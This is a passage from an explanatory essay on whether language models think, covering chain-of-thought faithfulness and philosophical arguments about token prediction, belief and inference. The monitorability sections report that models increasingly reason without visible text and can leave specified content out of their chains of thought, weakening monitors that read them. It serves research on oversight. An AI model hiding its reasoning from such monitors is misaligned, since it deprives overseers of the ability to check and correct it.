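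Their group's experiments with mazes support this. Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and others trained transformers to write out the steps of a standard search method before giving a route. The models sometimes wrote invalid steps and still gave a correct route. The researchers then trained other models on mazes paired with the steps for different mazes. These models did about as well as those trained on the correct steps, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

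For these models, "thinking" is clearly the wrong word for the text. But they were small networks trained on one kind of puzzle, and they could evidently find routes without relying on the content of the steps. The result shows that a chain of thought can be useful without being meaningful, but not that a general model makes no use of the steps when it works on a problem too long for one forward pass. Korbak and colleagues argue that on hard enough tasks a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, which follows from the way results pass between tokens.

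Experiments on larger models suggest that the choice of steps in written reasoning affects the answer, even if much of the text is unnecessary. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a larger model choose only the first token of each step in a smaller model's reasoning, such as "so" or "wait". These tokens made up 2.9 per cent of the text, and the smaller model's average accuracy rose by 6.2 per cent. The researchers also trained a small add-on that chooses such words without the larger model. On school mathematics problems, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 83.0 to 85.4 per cent and cut the average response from 1,938 tokens to 954.

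The moderately hard puzzles in Apple's study are further evidence. On these, the reasoning versions, which made one long attempt that built on itself, did better than the plain versions, even when the plain versions could use the same number of tokens on several shorter attempts.

Chains of thought also help people predict what a model will do. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, found that monitors that read them catch more misbehaviour than monitors that see only a model's actions, and that longer chains are usually more informative. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about what to write in their chains of thought, and got worse the longer they reasoned. If a model can't easily change its written steps when instructed, the steps are less likely to be written just for the reader. But ease of control doesn't directly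 measure faithfulness, and a model could leave out a hint it used without being told to.

How closely the text matches the computation depends partly on training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for chains of thought that carry information about its output. Afterwards, the text was more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose chains of thought nobody had tampered with. Developers can therefore make the written steps more informative about the answer, but steps that predict the answer may still leave out some of its causes.

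### Reasoning that nobody sees

A model that needed written steps for every hard problem would leave at least a partial record of its reasoning, but that need is shrinking. In September 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported safety researchers' view that OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the change by giving models mathematics problems to solve without writing any working. According to the Chinese news site ifeng's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people.

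The measure shows how hard a problem the model can solve without writing, but not how many dependent steps it takes, so we can't infer that Astra silently goes through 40 minutes' worth of a student's steps. A student works mostly on one step at a time, whereas a model can follow many lines in parallel within each layer and may recall a result that the student has to derive. A forward pass does a fixed amount of computation, so there must still be a limit, but 6 minutes was evidently far below what such systems could reach.

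OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that models reason better without written steps if their pretraining brought them to a lower perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, and is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. One plausible reason for the link is that writers often skip steps, so to predict the number after an equals sign, a model has to work it out without seeing those steps.

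Some changes to model architecture also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its residual stream through the same layers several times before it chooses a token. This lets the model take more dependent steps per token. It also lets results from the upper layers return to the lower ones without being written out as a word, which can carry only 17 bits. If the reports are right, Astra partly avoids the limitation that made written steps so useful.

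Models are also getting better at controlling the steps they do write. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase this control. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

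These results weaken the argument that hard problems force a model to reason in words. The argument still holds for problems that exceed what a forward pass can do, but it covers fewer problems as models get better at solving them silently. When a model can solve a problem silently, its chain of thought might be the reasoning that produces the answer, a summary of work already done, or an argument for an answer the model had reached before it wrote the first word.

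### The text, the activations or both

Each token in a chain of thought comes from a forward pass, and the text affects the answer only when the model processes it as input. If thinking is an activity, the text alone is a poor candidate for it, because text does nothing by itself. When a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning, as with the question about the spider's legs, the activations are the only candidate.

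For longer problems, the best candidate for thinking is the whole process of writing text and reading it back. In the sequence that starts from 27, the model computes 124, writes it down, and starts the next forward pass from what it wrote. It needs the text to keep its place and the forward passes to get to the next number. A person doing long division on paper relies on written figures in much the same way. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of someone's mind if the person relies on it as others rely on memory. One can doubt that and still accept that the written figures are part of how the person doing long division works out the answer.

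Researchers can test whether a particular written step plays this role by changing 124 to 126 in the text and seeing whether the next number becomes 63. If the model continues with 62, either it had already worked out the next step or it corrected the change by looking back at 41. Researchers could repeat the test while also changing the matching activations to help distinguish these cases. The results may well differ between steps of the same response, so there may be no single answer for all chains of thought.

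Unlike the word lists of the Jacobian lens, written steps contain whole claims that later forward passes can use as premises, so text and activations together are a stronger candidate for inference than either alone. The combination still doesn't meet Boghossian's condition that the reasoner must take the premise to support the conclusion. A model often writes "therefore" between premise and conclusion, but it learned to do so from the same kind of text that taught Claude 3.5 Haiku to write about carrying the 1.

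## The argument that predicting tokens is not thinking

Experiments on language models have found internal states that seem to stand for Texas, for a planned rhyme and for intermediate results in a calculation. Some people consider this beside the point. In their view the model only uses such states to predict tokens, and predicting tokens isn't thinking. They often treat that last step as obvious, but Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, offer an argument, which they call the argument from rationality:

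1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. Therefore language models do not think.

The conclusion follows because nothing can be both rational and not rational. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) explain that Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if its starting beliefs entail or at least confirm its conclusion. People who fall for well-known fallacies still meet this modest standard, since they draw sensible conclusions most of the time.

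### Premises about words

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". If the model thinks, it has presumably concluded that Austin is the capital. But according to Stoljar and Zhang, its premises would always be about statistical patterns in text, such as that "Austin" is the word most likely to come next. Drawing a conclusion about Texas from such a premise confuses a word with the thing it names, like concluding that the city has six letters because its name does. If a model usually reasoned like this, most of its inferences would be incorrect, and it would not be rational.

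The model's inference could take at least three forms:

| Premise | Conclusion | Is the inference correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "Austin" usually comes next in text like this | "Austin" is probably the next word | Yes |
| "Austin" usually comes next in text like this | Austin is the capital | Only if text like this is usually true |
| Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin | Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas | Yes |

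Stoljar and Zhang's argument requires most of a model's inferences to be like the one in the middle row, and even that one isn't clearly a mistake. Someone who found that nearly every document about Texas names Austin as the capital would have excellent evidence that it is. They would also have to believe that such documents are reliable, since detective stories link Sherlock Holmes, a fictional character, with Baker Street just as consistently. It is unclear where a model would get that belief about reliability.

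If the conclusion is about words too, the inference is correct. Gottlieb and colleagues report that Stoljar and Zhang consider this possibility and find little comfort in it, because the model would be reasoning correctly only about tokens. But it would still be reasoning, so the argument would show only that models don't think about the world, not that they don't think at all.

Token probabilities are also odd premises, because the model computes them last. A belief that "Austin" is the most likely next word could only be the result of the forward pass, so something else must have led to it. With the Dallas prompt, the "Texas" features helped lead to it, as the swap with California showed. If those features are about Texas, the inference is like the one in the bottom row. Denying that they are about Texas takes a theory of what gives an internal state its content, because the fact that the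 model predicts tokens doesn't settle what the features are about.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models do represent the world. They find evidence that models meet five conditions for representation from the philosophical literature. Three are the familiar ones about information, use and selection. The other two are that a system's states take part in recognisable reasoning and that they mirror the structure of what they represent.

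One of their main examples is a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the rules or the board. It learned to predict mostly legal moves. The researchers trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a model trained without any games that began with one of them did equally well on those games.

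The legal moves in Othello depend on where the pieces are, so a model can predict the next token well by keeping track of the board. Later research suggested that the model uses thousands of narrow rules, rather than a few general principles, to choose a move from the board. That makes it less like a person reasoning about the game, but the rules still start from the position of the pieces. Othello is an easy case, however, because the list of moves completely determines the board, while text about Dallas doesn't determine where Dallas is and can be wrong about it.

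### Whether a thinker has to be rational

Stoljar and Zhang support the claim that thinkers are rational by imagining a supposed thinker whose evidence never supports any of its conclusions. They think we should say that it isn't a thinker, rather than that it is an extremely irrational one. They present the claim as true by and large, not as a necessary truth.

Gottlieb and colleagues disagree. An irrational person makes incorrect inferences, but these are still inferences, and making inferences is a way of thinking. For example, a teacher who marks a student's inference wrong still accepts that the student made one.

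Two very different theories of inference both count a mistaken inference as an inference. Boghossian's theory requires a reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion, and someone can do that even when the premises don't support it, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent still sees the stick. The philosopher Cameron Buckner counts some judgements of similarity as inferences. His example is a group of lions that learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed. On his account, a lioness who misjudges the depth of the sand and gets kicked has still made an inference.

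Stoljar and Zhang accept that thinkers make mistakes, as these examples show. But the student and the lioness are presumably right about most things, while Stoljar and Zhang's imagined thinker is never right. Gottlieb and colleagues come closer to that case by imagining a mind with a bad rule built in. Suppose a creature always concludes "not B" from "if A then B" and "A". Its rule works the same way whatever A and B are about, so on some theories the creature is making inferences, all of them wrong.

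But anyone who studied this creature would soon suspect that its word for "not" doesn't mean "not". Some philosophers, including Donald Davidson, have built a theory of mind called interpretationism on this kind of reasoning. According to this theory, a thinker's beliefs and desires are whichever ones make the best sense of its behaviour. If making sense of a thinker includes finding it mostly reasonable, thinkers are rational by nature.

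Interpretationism supports the claim that thinkers are rational, but it undermines the claim that a chatbot wouldn't be rational if it were thinking. Someone trying to make the best sense of a chatbot's answers about Dallas would credit it with beliefs about Texas, because those make its answers reasonable. Beliefs about word frequencies would make the same answers look like blunders. To keep both claims, Stoljar and Zhang need a separate reason to hold that the model's premises are about words.

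### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues don't conclude that language models reason. Something can also be arational, meaning neither rational nor irrational. Rocks are arational because they don't think at all. If language models think, they may do so only by association, which would make them arational too.

An association is a link that leads from one thought to another without any rule or reason connecting them. We ordinarily count this as thinking in people, as when someone says that hearing "Paris" made them think of France. Gottlieb and colleagues see no reason to use a different standard for models.

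To tell associations from inferences, they ask what would change the step from one thought to the next. Suppose you eat lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and vomit, and from then on the smell makes you feel sick. Learning that someone had poisoned that dish won't stop the smell from making you feel sick. But if you had inferred from your illness that lutefisk is bad for you, you could drop that belief as soon as you heard about the poison.

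Two kinds of learning do weaken an association. In extinction, you meet one of the linked things again and again without the other, as when a dog hears a bell many times and gets no food. In counterconditioning, the association acquires the opposite value, for instance when something you liked starts to bring punishment. Gottlieb and colleagues' test is that if only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a step in someone's thinking, and reasons can't, the step is probably associative. They apply it to four ways of changing what a trained model does:

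| Way of changing the model | How they classify it | Their reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | Extinction | A model that expects "furiously" after "sleep" stops doing so after many texts in which it doesn't follow |
| Training on human ratings | Counterconditioning | Low scores discourage replies such as "that's a stupid question" |
| Changing the temperature | Not a direct change | It is like altering someone's thoughts with electrodes, which would work on inferences and associations alike |
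| Giving the model information in a prompt | Not a rational intervention | The parameters stay the same, so the model can't acquire a belief |

The classification of training seems reasonable, but how a network learned a step may reveal little about what kind of step it is. In Nanda and colleagues' small network, the same training produced both the memorised sums and the general procedure for adding. Only the memorised sums look like associations, but the test can't distinguish them from the procedure, because nobody could have argued the network out of either one.

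### New evidence in a prompt

Gottlieb and colleagues recognise that prompts are the hardest case for their view. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the team is meeting in Room 12, then says that Room 12 has flooded and its meetings have moved to Room 30. When the user asks where the meeting is, the chatbot answers "Room 30". It seems to have changed its answer for a good reason.

Their reply depends on distinguishing a reason that supports a conclusion from a reason that leads someone to draw it. The news of the flood supports the answer "Room 30", but they argue that the news can be the model's own reason only if the model believes it. They place a model's beliefs, if it has any, in its parameters, which don't change during a conversation. So, on their view, the model can't come to believe that the room has flooded.

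Goldstein and Levinstein reject this view of belief. They distinguish lasting representations, stored in the parameters, from temporary ones, which exist as activations while the model processes a prompt and can change with new information. They add that people forget some of their beliefs too. This seems right. If you hear about the flood and walk to Room 30, you went there because of the flood, even if you've forgotten it a week later. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements as thoughts, so they need to explain why such judgements can't be reasons.

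The message changes the model's starting point but no step in its processing, so they could answer that it isn't a rational intervention. But the same is true of people. News of the flood changes what you believe about the room, but not how you use a meeting's location to work out where to go. If a new starting point doesn't count as a rational intervention, people hardly ever undergo one either.

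We can make the test more demanding by adding a third message:

| Third message | Answer that fits the evidence |
|---|---|
| Room 30 has a new carpet | Room 30 |
| The report of the flood was a mistake, and nothing has moved | Room 12 |
| The report was a mistake, but the meeting is staying in Room 30 anyway | Room 30 |

Telling the model that there was no flood is like telling the diner about the poison. If the model had only learned to associate the meeting with Room 30, the correction should make little difference, and mentioning Room 30 again might even strengthen the association. A model that gives the right answer each time is responding to how the messages bear on one another, but a few right answers would not be enough to show this, because the model may have learned common patterns of correction from its training text. Researchers would need to test many unfamiliar cases, including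 some where the most strongly associated answer is wrong.

A model told that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 will answer that 4 goes with 9, as if it had found the rule 2x + 1. Gottlieb and colleagues concede that this doesn't look much like associative learning. Chatbots also routinely handle simple corrections like the one about the flood. So the claim that models think only by association seems too strong, though much of what they do may well be associative.

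### Mechanisms, training goals and levels

Other deflationists are concerned more with how we talk about these systems than with rationality. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, warns against using words such as "believes" and "thinks" carelessly, especially for a bare model, meaning the trained network without the product built around it. If we ask a model which country is south of Rwanda, it may answer "Burundi". In Shanahan's view, we have really asked it which words are likely to come next, and knowing that isn't the same as knowing geography, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" isn't the same as knowing a fact about a star.

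Shanahan's main objection is that a bare model can't check what it produces against anything outside its text. He therefore finds the word "belief" less misleading for a larger system that can look things up and correct itself, or see and act. By that standard, giving a chatbot a search engine brings it closer to having beliefs, even if its parameters stay the same. He also finds reasoning harder to rule out than belief, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on its subject.

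His description of the question is accurate but incomplete, because finding the next word can require solving another problem. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and that predicting the end of a syllogism is a logical one. A model trained on next-token prediction may learn to reason, but the training doesn't guarantee it.

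Some people try to debunk the idea that language models have minds by pointing to the mechanism (it's just multiplying matrices) or the training goal (it just learned to predict the next token). Either way, they claim that we already have a full explanation of the model's behaviour, so we don't need to attribute beliefs or reasoning to it. This argument works only if their explanation competes with one based on beliefs and reasoning, and is better.

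Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that explaining a model's output by its computation competes with explaining it by mental states. Most people accept that a person's action can be explained both by events in the brain and by what the person wanted. Anyone who rejects the second kind of explanation for models has to reject it for people too or explain why the two cases differ.

They also doubt that the debunker's explanation is better. It is simpler, but it fits any output, so it can't predict which one the model will give. A model with random parameters multiplies matrices too, so matrix multiplication alone can't explain why a trained model answers "Austin". If a model can work out what other people believe, it should do well on new stories about characters with false beliefs. If the model fails when someone changes a few details, that counts against the hypothesis that it has this ability.

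A stronger debunking argument is that models train on many descriptions of human experience, which plausibly explains why they can write about having feelings, whether or not they have any. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this. They defend only "modest inflationism", the view that we can attribute undemanding mental states such as beliefs to a model, if we understand a belief as an internal state with the right content and effects. They recommend much more caution about attributing consciousness.

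Part of their case is that many people naturally treat chatbots as having minds. This is weak evidence, because people reacted similarly to ELIZA, and developers now train chatbots on human writing and human approval. Their point about levels is stronger, but it only removes an objection, because Marr's cash register can also be described at several levels and it doesn't think. Whether a model thinks depends on what researchers find at the level of its procedures.

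Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, applies the point about levels to the processes that shaped people and models. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction. Alexander compares next-token prediction more closely to predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting what the senses will register next and adjusting its connections to predict better. On this theory, people are also predictors at the level of learning, but neither people nor models have to think about prediction when they use what they have learned.

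Alexander's example is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions, and compares positions by rotating the curve. A line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction, but Claude doesn't do it by remembering how often a line break follows a particular word.

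The comparison with evolution shows that a system's states need not be about the goal that shaped it. The comparison with predictive coding is less secure, because it depends on a theory of the brain that may not be right, and Alexander grants that the match isn't exact. "Next-token predictor" also describes the output of a finished model as well as its training goal. The model still produces a score for every possible token at each step, and people don't produce lists of the sensations they expect. But that difference is in the form of the output, and we learn almost nothing about how a person decides what to write from the fact that they type one character at a time.

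### The premise that the short argument leaves out

The argument "it computes probabilities, so it doesn't think" isn't valid as it stands, because weather forecasters compute probabilities and they think. Spreadsheets also compute them and presumably don't think. People often say that a model *only* computes probabilities. If they mean that its outputs are probabilities, they are right, but this doesn't explain how the model arrives at them. If they mean that nothing inside the model resembles an intermediate step in reasoning, the experiments with Texas and California are evidence against this.

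The argument therefore needs a premise that connects computing token probabilities with not thinking. Searle would supply the premise that no program is enough for understanding, but that would apply equally to a program that proved theorems by strict logic, so the probabilities would be irrelevant. Stoljar and Zhang argue that a token predictor would reason badly, by drawing conclusions about the world from facts about words, and that thinkers don't generally reason that badly.

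*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that models trained only on text have no information about the things words refer to, so they can't intend to refer to those things, and what they write has no meaning. Goldstein and Levinstein give reasons to doubt the first step. A barometer carries information about a coming storm although the storm hasn't touched it, because a fall in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Text about cats likewise carries information about cats, because cats are among its causes. Many current models also process images, so an argument about models trained only on text would not apply to them.

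Even if a model's outputs were meaningless, the model could still think. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who knows no French sounding out French sentences. We wouldn't doubt that this person has beliefs, even if we doubted that the sentences meant anything when this person said them.

The argument could instead rest on the premise that thinkers have coherent beliefs. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that next-word predictors will inevitably give incoherent probabilities when asked about the world. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60 per cent and the chance of no rain at 50 per cent. Those estimates make 60 cents a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, and 50 cents a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Anyone who bought both bets at those prices would spend $1.10 and get back a dollar whatever the weather.

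This would be a defect in an agent that makes decisions, but it is only a failure to be ideally rational, and people's probability judgements are often incoherent too. Someone can give inconsistent odds on rain and still make mostly correct inferences, which is all that Stoljar and Zhang's standard requires. How incoherent a model is also matters, since it might come close to coherence without achieving it. Betz and Richardson argue, from experiments with older models trained on specially designed text, that such models can hold coherent degrees of belief and revise them rationally when they get new evidence.

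The most promising premise is about action. Goldstein and Levinstein note that nearly every theory of belief and desire requires stable dispositions to act as well as internal representations, and they think it is still open whether models have such dispositions. Agents that write software are some of the best evidence that models do. These agents divide a task into parts, test their code and try something else when a plan fails. This behavior is easy to describe in terms of beliefs about the code and a desire to finish the task.

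However, a language model gets its goals from the user, often starts a new session with no memory of the last, and can behave very differently after a slight change in wording. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the changes in behaviour. Experiments that vary a task's wording but not its goal could help decide between these possibilities. These doubts about stable goals do not follow from the fact that a model computes probabilities, and a system without stable goals could still draw inferences.

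### How much of the dispute is about a word

*A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) makes fun of arguments like these by depicting a dispute over terms in which hardly anyone disagrees about what the model does. A speaker wants to talk about a model's beliefs, and an audience member objects that only people can believe things. The speaker offers "subjective distributions", but "subjective" implies experience. "Probability distribution" has a problem too, because the numbers may not behave like real probabilities. The speaker then tries "belief-like representation", and someone asks what that means.

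Stating a dispute without the disputed word helps show how much of it is about the word itself. Several disagreements about thinking remain when stated this way, including whether a model's "Texas" features represent a place or only a word, whether the model drops a conclusion when the user withdraws the evidence for it, and whether it pursues the same goal when the user rephrases a request. Experiments can help answer these questions, although the first also depends on a theory of what makes a feature represent one thing rather than another.

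Other disagreements are only about which words to use. Two people might agree that a step in a model is associative but disagree about whether to call it thinking. They might agree that a model uses a piece of information for the rest of a conversation and then loses it, but disagree about whether that was a belief. Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that objections to calling association "thinking" are close to verbal. Shanahan says that asking whether something "really" has beliefs means asking whether we still want to use the word once we know more about the thing. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the possibility that our existing concepts don't settle the matter, in which case we would have to decide how to revise them.

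Some decisions about whether to call token prediction thinking are still better than others. Someone who refuses to call association thinking in a model should also refuse to call it thinking in people, or explain the difference. The choice of words also affects what users expect. If a developer says that a chatbot believes something, users may assume that it has checked the claim and will give the same answer tomorrow. If they hear that it just predicts the next word, they may assume that it can only repeat what others have written, and be unprepared when it solves a problem that nobody had solved before.
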